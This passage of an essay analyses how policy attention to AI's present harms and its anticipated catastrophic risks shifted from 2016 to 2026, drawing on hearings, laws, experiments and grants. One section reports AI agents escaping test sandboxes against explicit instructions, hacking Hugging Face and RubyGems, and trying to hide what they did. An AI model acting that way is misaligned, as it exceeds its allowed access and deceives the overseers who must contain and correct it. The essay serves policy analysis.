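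Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, gave a different defence of speculation in 2010. As Bareis and colleagues report it, he argued that public debate gives technology developers visions of the future, and that this can outweigh the danger of tunnel vision. If so, speculation is a way to explore what people want, which makes it reasonable work for philosophers but a poor basis for regulation. Bareis and colleagues still ask when using imagined futures becomes inappropriate. They cite the view that no checklist can answer this, and that people can only train a "virtue of proportionality".

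Spending on nanotechnology gives some reason to doubt that the amount of ethical attention was fixed. Between 2005 and the 2012 budget request, the American initiative put more than $390 million into education and research on ethical, legal and social questions, compared with nearly $575 million for safety research. Two university centres on nanotechnology and society existed because Congress had asked for them in the 2003 Act. Much of this money came because of the promises made for nanotechnology, and without them it would not have gone to scholars studying silica dust instead. Nordmann's warning applies better to people whose time is limited, such as the toxicologists who could test a new fibre and the regulators who had to decide what to do about it.

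## Artificial intelligence from 2016 to 2024 and the claim that distant dangers crowd out present harms

In 2007 Alfred Nordmann complained that speculation about nanotechnology was drawing ethical concern away from present problems. Critics made much the same complaint about AI in 2023, but by then AI systems had been harming people for years, and reporters, courts and a parliamentary inquiry had documented the damage. The new dispute was about whether officials who worried about AI's anticipated risks were neglecting the established harms of the same technology.

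### Harms on record before ChatGPT

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, often because of a missing signature or another small error, and made many of them repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a scoring model that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor to choose which claims its staff should check. A parliamentary committee reported on the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

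In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to an image from a shop's camera.

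Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, credit investigative reporters with bringing both the Dutch scandal and COMPAS to light. Both got attention, but little of it went to AI as a subject. Much of the damage in the Dutch case would have happened without the model. Dutch politicians argued mainly about a benefits law that demanded full repayment for small mistakes, and about officials who had kept information from parliament. A search of Dutch parliamentary business for "AI" would therefore miss most of the attention the scandal got.

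### The rise in the counts after 2022

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was built on a large language model, a system that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Millions of people tried it within weeks. Legislators could try it themselves, whereas few of them had ever tried a benefits-scoring model.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. State legislatures passed fewer than 10 AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. Federal regulations on AI rose from 1 in 2016 to 58 in 2025.

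The state series includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it omits laws on facial recognition or automated scoring that use other words. Part of the rise is probably a change in vocabulary, because legislators had more reason to use the phrase once it was in fashion, much as companies had put "nano" on their products. The series also gives equal weight to laws with opposing aims. Montana's 2025 law protecting a "right to compute" and a California law on chatbots that talk to children each count as one.

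The number of witnesses, which does not depend on how laws are worded, rose sevenfold in one year. Recorded harm had not grown nearly as much. But ChatGPT was unfamiliar to the public, came with enormous claims about its future, and gave many more people a way to use or misuse AI. Because these changes came together, the rise alone is not enough to tell which mattered most. The small fall afterwards is slightly more informative. Hearings on recombinant DNA fell from nineteen days in 1977 to one in 1978, whereas the number of AI witnesses fell by only 22% in two years, even as chatbots became ordinary. A steeper fall would be likely if novelty had been the main cause. However, the models were also becoming more capable, so the danger was not constant.

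From 2017 to 2025, 113 witnesses spoke at hearings on the general governance of AI and 74 at hearings on national security and defence. In the House of Representatives, 49 spoke on national security, 20 on users' risks and rights, and 18 on privacy and law. Stanford HAI has no category for extinction or other catastrophes, which would mostly fall under general governance. National security was the subject that most clearly outranked present harms to individuals.

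### The EU's AI Act gains a second layer

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits, and left most others almost alone. The Dutch tax authority's model would have been an obvious candidate for the strict duties. The draft had no rules for a model that could do thousands of tasks and had no particular purpose.

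Some governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT. France, which chaired the negotiations between member states in early 2022, proposed provisions on "general-purpose" AI that May, and ministers agreed on a version six days after ChatGPT came out. The chatbot made the gap widely apparent. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes how the EU began to debate whether the Act should cover the responsible development and release of AI as well as its use. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the makers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models.

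Negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023. Makers of general-purpose models have to document them and summarise their training data. Makers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The law presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The law's explanatory text lists systemic risks including help with chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias and discrimination. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024, and it entered into force that August.

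ChatGPT therefore led to new rules in the law, but the earlier ones on benefits, hiring and policing survived. *AI Safety* (2024), a critique of the sudden enthusiasm for safety, also traces the Act to discussions that began earlier and finds its tone quite different. This is evidence against the simplest version of the crowding-out claim, that a government drops the harms it was already working on when it turns to powerful models. But foundation models took up much of the negotiators' time in the last months of bargaining, and nobody can say what the negotiators would otherwise have improved.

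### From an extinction statement to Bletchley

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the methods behind these models, left Google to speak freely about the danger. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is an existential risk, a term that also covers any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. More than 100 professors of AI signed the statement, according to *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), as did the heads of the leading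 AI companies.

Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The statement can only be part of the reason, because Sunak's government had set up a taskforce on foundation models in April, and he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement appeared. *From Turing to Tomorrow* also attributes the summit to Britain's search for a global role. The government turned the taskforce towards safety and put the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth in charge. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened in the spring of 2023, and Britain already had an organisation that could take advantage of it.

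The UK's AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and also mentioned bias and privacy. Of the four round tables on risks, three dealt with dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they had chosen dangers that needed a new international discussion, and that existing national and international work was better suited to dealing with misinformation and discrimination.

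*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) credits the summit with making AI safety a global policy concern and with leading the United States, Britain, Japan and several other governments to set up AI safety institutes. In December 2023, 29 countries met in New Delhi under the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. *AI Safety*, however, considers their declaration friendlier to innovation and interprets it as accepting some compromises on safety.

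### Who steered legislators' attention

American politicians were discussing the ethics of AI before the alarm of 2023. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to measure how often each source discussed innovation, competition with other countries, and ethics, which included bias, privacy and inequality. Almost none of Congress's messages on AI mentioned ethics at the start of 2017, but about half did by the end of 2019, more than mentioned innovation.

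The public does not seem to have caused this rise. When the number of public messages in a week rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 22% more on AI. The figure was 20% for messages on innovation and 13% for messages on ethics, but the ethics result could easily be chance, and only about 5% of the public messages concerned ethics. People who use the hashtag are not typical citizens, and many probably have a commercial interest. A news event could also have prompted both groups to post in the same week. Still, the pattern suggests that Congress learned to worry about AI's present harms from specialists rather than from public alarm.

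In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank on a field experiment, emailing about 7,300 state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams or the rivalry between the United States and China. Some gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and others only described the think tank. Legislators who got a story were 30% more likely to click on the material, register or attend than those who got only the description. Expert information did about as well as stories, and ethical themes did about as well as economic ones in both parties.

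A story about one man who suffered an established harm could therefore hold legislators' attention as effectively as competition with China. The experiment also offers a rare clue about how officials respond to novelty, because legislators in states without an AI law were more likely to engage. The researchers could not control which states had laws, so other differences between states may explain the gap. Engagement such as clicking on an email also takes much less effort than holding a hearing.

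At hearings, committees decide who speaks. Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses by sector:

| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other, including civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 2019–20 | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 2021–22 | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 2023–24 | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 2025 | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Industry's share of congressional witnesses was already 28% before ChatGPT reached most people, and it did not rise in the Congress that was in session during the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. It rose in 2025, when policymakers in Washington were more interested in promoting AI. The alarm brought many more company witnesses to Congress, but the number of witnesses from other groups, except government officials, grew at a similar rate.

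Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings held in 2023 and 2024 by the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. The witness list is more mixed than this suggests. Eight of the 21 worked for technology companies. Leach also counts Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two academics with industry ties, among the industry participants, but both had come to ask for stricter rules. Four witnesses at the last hearing had previously worked for Google, Meta or OpenAI or sat on OpenAI's board, and all four criticised how the companies behave. One of them, David Evan Harris, was also an adviser to a civil society project, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. No witness appeared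 as the victim of a wrongful arrest or a biased decision, although news publishers spoke about their own business losses.

Leach's stronger finding is that senators repeated company witnesses' hopeful predictions with the doubts removed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, hoped that future tools might help to cure cancer and conceded that existing ones could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Witnesses and senators also treated AI as unstoppable and as a contest that America had to win. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." If distant possibilities crowded out present harms in these hearings, they were mostly hoped-for benefits rather than dangers.

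State governments show the same pattern. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The committees discussed benefits more thoroughly than risks in nearly every sector, and their discussion of risks was brief and vague. Warnings about extinction hardly explain this, because a committee that thinks of AI mainly as a source of jobs and better services will pay little attention to wrongful arrests with or without such warnings.

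### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk from AI reduces attention to its established harms. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that it was important "to recognise when sci-fi is dressed up as science". In June *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In August the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made the same argument in *Scientific American*, citing wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.

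The critics argue that officials can take up only a few matters at once, and that a danger to all of humanity sounds more urgent than a danger to some people. The people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that build them, so a debate about future models gives these companies a larger say. This was one of *Nature*'s two main objections. Rules for models that do not exist also cost the companies nothing yet, while rules on bias, copyright or privacy would cost them money at once. Investors, meanwhile, take a warning that a product may overpower humanity as a sign that it is extraordinarily powerful. *Nature* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. All of this could happen even if the people who give the warnings are sincere.

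Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, had named the last of these mechanisms "criti-hype" in 2021. He meant the practice of turning a company's boasts about its invention into warnings without first checking whether the invention works as advertised. The term also applies to claims about present dangers. Vinsel criticized, for example, the belief that social media companies can control what people do. Similarly, a critic who overstates the accuracy of facial recognition in order to condemn it also helps to promote it.

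Later versions of the argument add that nobody can regulate a machine before knowing what it is like. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), governments are devoting attention and money to rules that they cannot design "without the threatened entity", while people come to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which appeared the day after the extinction statement, challenged the signatories' sincerity, arguing that company heads who believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments.

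Critics of the hypothesis dispute its account of investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) say they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the worry. The dates support them, since Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, four months before the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening legislators is a risky way for a company to avoid regulation. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter asking for a pause, so the group is not neutral, but this part of their argument does not depend on trusting them.

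The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, objects to the way the critics weigh the danger. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention. He suggests commercial flying, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a rough guide to the highest risk people should tolerate. A one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 800 deaths. In a survey often cited in this debate, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, which gives an expected toll of 400 million.

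Price's principle shows why *Nature* could not dismiss the danger by calling it speculative. It does not show how much time the danger should get, because that depends on what the time would achieve. One objection is that advocates could use the same reasoning to invent endless disasters. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are nowhere near tiny. But a survey of experts is weak evidence about something that has never happened, and those who reject the 5% figure will not accept the conclusion.

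Much of the disagreement over distraction is about this number. People who think extinction is practically impossible will regard any time spent on it as wasted, whether or not it took time away from work on discrimination, while those who believe the 5% figure might accept even a real loss of attention to discrimination. Whether that loss occurred is a separate question that researchers can test.

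### A test on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its immediate harms, or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content more than in tone.

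Participants then judged what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be if it happened. The table shows how much reading about existential threats changed their answers. An adjusted P value accounts for the number of comparisons, since some differences will look real by chance when there are many. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

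| Judgment | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
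| Immediate harm would be serious | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Six of the seven results on immediate harm also rose, but only one of these increases was statistically significant. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

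The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 in how serious people thought present harms were. It narrowly missed statistical significance and is close to what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Study 3 repeated the question and found a small rise. Its published P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which rules out a fall much larger than 0.2. The two results average to a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real. People in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while people in Study 3 rated them all. Seeing every harm together may have stopped some people from giving lower ratings to the ordinary ones. Chance is the more likely explanation, but the result deserves another test.

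The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make the public care less about bias or lost jobs, but they do not show what months of such headlines would do. More importantly, they measured how concerned people were, not how officials divide their time. A participant can rate every danger as serious, but a committee with limited time has to choose which ones to address. Officials also hear from lobbyists, donors and foreign governments, which the experiments did not include. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the finding as evidence about individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

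### Counting policies, grants and headlines

Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence about institutions, which Grunewald gathered in 2023. Grunewald works on AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. He looked at policies, internet searches and grants, and found little sign that existing concerns were getting less attention.

The most important policy was President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. It also directed agencies to address discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses. If concern about extinction had crowded out these present harms, the order would probably have been much narrower. That concern may still have reduced the attention they received, but we cannot know what the order would have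 contained without it.

Searches for AI ethics and for most of its leading advocates held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. Grunewald estimated how searches for each topic moved with interest in existential risk, controlling for general interest in AI. Most of the relationships were indistinguishable from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by the same amount. These estimates assume that nothing else affected both interest in existential risk and searches for the other topics, which is doubtful given how much AI news there was that year.

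Grants are a better measure of commitment. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, almost four times as much a year. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work centred on present harms and the public interest. Alarm about distant dangers may even have made donors keener to fund work on present harms. But distant dangers could still crowd out present harms in a legislature, which cannot add hours to its session the way a foundation can add money to its budget.

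Existential risk received a small share of newspaper coverage. Allaham and colleagues used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles about negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) mentioned societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception. Legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%, existential risks in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%. The language model often disagreed with human coders about the category, so small differences mean little, but the gap between societal and existential risks would remain even if many articles were misclassified. The categories mix present harms with predictions. For example, a forecast that AI will take half of all office jobs counts as a societal risk.

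California's decisions in September 2024 also count against the hypothesis. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the largest models. He objected that it ignored smaller, specialised systems that might be just as dangerous, and he worried about its effect on the state's AI companies.

Britain provides the best evidence for the claim that distant dangers crowd out present harms. The taskforce that became its AI safety institute began with £100 million, while in February 2024 the government announced £10 million to prepare all its existing regulators for AI. That comparison leaves out the staff and budgets those regulators already had for their ordinary work. The £100 million was also originally meant, before the extinction statement, to help Britain build and adopt foundation models. The turn to safety therefore seems to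 have taken money from promoting AI, and there is no sign that it took any from work on discrimination. Even so, a minister who saw the Dutch scandal as the most pressing lesson would probably have divided the money differently.

All of these comparisons set one AI danger against another. If talk of extinction made legislators more interested in AI as a whole, work on biased algorithms could have benefited, while subjects unrelated to AI, such as silica dust or road deaths, could have lost attention. Congress heard 113 more witnesses on AI in 2023 than in 2022, and nobody has worked out which other subjects lost committee time to them.

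## Artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed just before the Bletchley summit. This cancelled both the order's requirements on safety testing and its instructions on discrimination and job losses. Migineishvili and colleagues note that Trump's officials regarded such policies as barriers to innovation.

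The critics of 2023 had feared that concern about extinction would draw attention away from present harms. Trump's order ended federal measures on both. The wish to build AI quickly and stay ahead of China displaced both concerns.

### The turn away from safety

In February 2025 France hosted a successor to the Bletchley summit and named it the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than safety. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff cite American statements at the summit as one sign that AI policy was moving from bipartisan cooperation to partisan conflict. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, Britain partly because it thought the text dealt too little with national security.

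Republicans in Congress then proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told other agencies to look for federal money they could withhold. In the order he criticised a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms and asked for a draft federal law to override state rules, except those on children's safety and most of those on data centres.

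The exemptions suggest which AI problems had become politically safe to act on. A year later, candidates in the congressional elections were campaigning on children and data centres.

### What became of the safety institutes

Downs expected the bodies that governments create during an alarm to outlast it. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute after the alarm of 2023. Both still exist, but they have had very different histories.

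Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This is close to what the distraction hypothesis predicts, since an organisation with limited staff gave up work on a present harm to concentrate on graver dangers. But ministers also told the institute to study fraud and child sexual abuse, which are established harms. The timing suggests they were also thinking about relations with Washington.

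The institute has since grown. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, reports that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop stronger agents, but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The institute began as a research body with no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model.

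The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A year later, a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The next month the centre's head, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Nobody gave a reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026).

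In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details were confidential. The White House had still not published the framework the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the same story, adds that the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

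Peters and Hogwood, who tested Downs's model by counting changes to federal organisations, would probably have recorded each new name as a succession. They would then have counted more activity in Washington, with two changes, than in London, with one. Money, leadership and published work are better evidence, and by those measures the British institute has lasted, while the American one has survived mainly as an office. The same burst of attention produced both institutes, so their later paths depended largely on who governed.

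### Agents that escaped and a researcher who resigned

By 2026 companies were running their models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers test agents in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to have no connection to the outside world. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) describes how a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from one. They reached the open internet against explicit instructions, worked together, hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their models had also escaped during tests. In September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before they hacked Hugging Face.

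The attention to these incidents was a response to real events, not hype. They have done little harm so far compared with ordinary cybercrime, and none of these accounts includes a death. But the Oregon psychologists found in the 1980s that how much an accident worries people depends on what they learn from it about future danger. The escapes showed that leading companies could not reliably contain their agents and that agents might break a direct instruction. They did not show whether an agent could or would kill people on a large scale.

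On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Phillips thinks the escapes prompted him. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, said extinction could happen in the next few years.

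These were claims about an anticipated risk, made by people who knew the technology well. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic, which is good evidence that he was sincere but not that he was right. Hubinger and Marks worked for the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments, so an official should not count the three as independent estimates. A 10% chance of extinction is also a much weaker claim than a prediction that extinction will happen, and some people in the public debate confused the two.

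### What Congress did in September 2026

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists some of their ideas. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, which would require developers to build in a "kill switch" for a person to shut a system down.

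The proposal for a select committee shows how scarce attention is inside Congress. Some members disliked it because a new committee might take work from existing ones. The senior Democrat on one committee, who thought Coxon was wrong, supported the proposal anyway. This member said it would be a waste for staff to spend time learning about AI when a new panel could "do that work for me."

The House was due to meet for only four more days before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of treating extinction as urgent. They did schedule a vote on electricity costs, and on 16 September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, as CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026) reports. The bill would require states to consider rules that make data centres, rather than other customers, pay for the extra power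 lines and equipment the data centres need, but states could reject those rules.

Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) helps to explain why members chose this subject. Both main sponsors were in close races. In a late-August poll of 1,000 people, 65% said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, including 52% of Republicans. A committee had approved the bill by 52 to 0 in June, before Coxon resigned, so it was ready when leaders wanted something to pass. Santaliz (2026), in *House votes to curb AI data center costs*, called the bill a "tangible response" to a dispute that mattered in the elections. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, said that it "does nothing to meaningfully address the rising costs". Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, thought it was useful mainly as a show of bipartisan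 support for what states and cities were already doing.

A week later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They too had started before the resignation, since Politico reported their plan on 3 September. According to Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would:

- ban any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity
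- pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has rules in place
- have the agency supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for companies

The bill's definition of superintelligence may be too broad. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the ban would cover systems already in use. Models that outperform most people on many written tasks could arguably qualify, so a court would have to decide what counts as a "broad range". In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much smaller measures.

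No one appears to have published a count of the year's federal AI bills by subject. The table lists five mentioned in reporting on Congress between June and September 2026.

| Bill | Main subject | Progress reported by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Electricity costs | Passed the House, 417 to 3 |
| Heinrich's bill on grid costs | Electricity costs | Introduced |
| Obernolte's bill on the testing centre | Standards and testing | Approved by a House committee |
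| Lieu and Moran's "kill switch" bill | Loss of control | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Extinction and loss of control | Introduced |

Of the five bills, two concern electricity and two concern loss of control, but only an electricity bill passed either chamber. None is mainly about bias, jobs or children. The five are weak evidence about Congress as a whole, because reporters writing about data centres and extinction naturally mention bills on those subjects.

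### What voters heard

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Extinction was not a main theme. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. It also found that industry-backed campaign groups did badly and those that wanted stricter safety rules did well. Strong legislation became much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

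The candidates' choice of subjects fits an earlier experiment. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes how 1,063 people responded to messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children motivated people most to act, while messages about existential risk motivated them least in every demographic group. The Centre, a think tank that wants stronger rules for AI, recommends talking about everyday worries to build support for measures against larger dangers. If this works, talking about present harms will help put distant ones on the agenda, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

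The test measured what moves the public. Members of Congress reacted to Coxon within days, so a warning about extinction may be better at getting officials to talk than at getting voters to organise. Measures on electricity costs had voter support, and the House voted on them first.

### Why bias divides the parties

Algorithmic discrimination was the best-documented harm of AI before ChatGPT. Research on state governments suggests that it later lost policy attention for reasons that had little to do with fears of human extinction.

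Migineishvili and colleagues compared the reports of 18 state AI committees with 65 research documents that classify AI risks. They counted any mention of a risk, however short. All but one of the reports date from 2023 or later.

| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 11 of 18 | 70% |
| AI that works worse for some groups | 9 of 18 | 17% |
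| Inequality and worse jobs | 8 of 18 | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 3 of 18 | 38% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 of 18 | 57% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 0 of 18 | 48% |

None of the committees mentioned extinction, the danger that had dominated the news in 2023, so talk of it can hardly have pushed discrimination out of their reports. The comparison is uneven, because Migineishvili and colleagues chose research documents meant to list every risk, whereas a committee may leave out risks its state cannot control. Who advised the committees may also matter. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and 3 from civic groups.

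Jacobson and colleagues explain how discrimination became harder to legislate on. In late 2021 and early 2022 they surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states, and 73% agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, with little difference between the parties. The parties differed more on specifics, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoring formal regulation. Similarly, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

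They also followed four state laws through debate. A 2019 Idaho bill on programs that predict whether defendants are safe to release first required proof that the programs were free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was the problem. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then focused on the programs' secrecy, arguing that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box." Legislators removed the bias requirement, kept the one on openness and passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on racial discrimination in insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. The next year, some Colorado Republicans supported limits on facial recognition after a debate in which six academics testified and discrimination was only one of several concerns.

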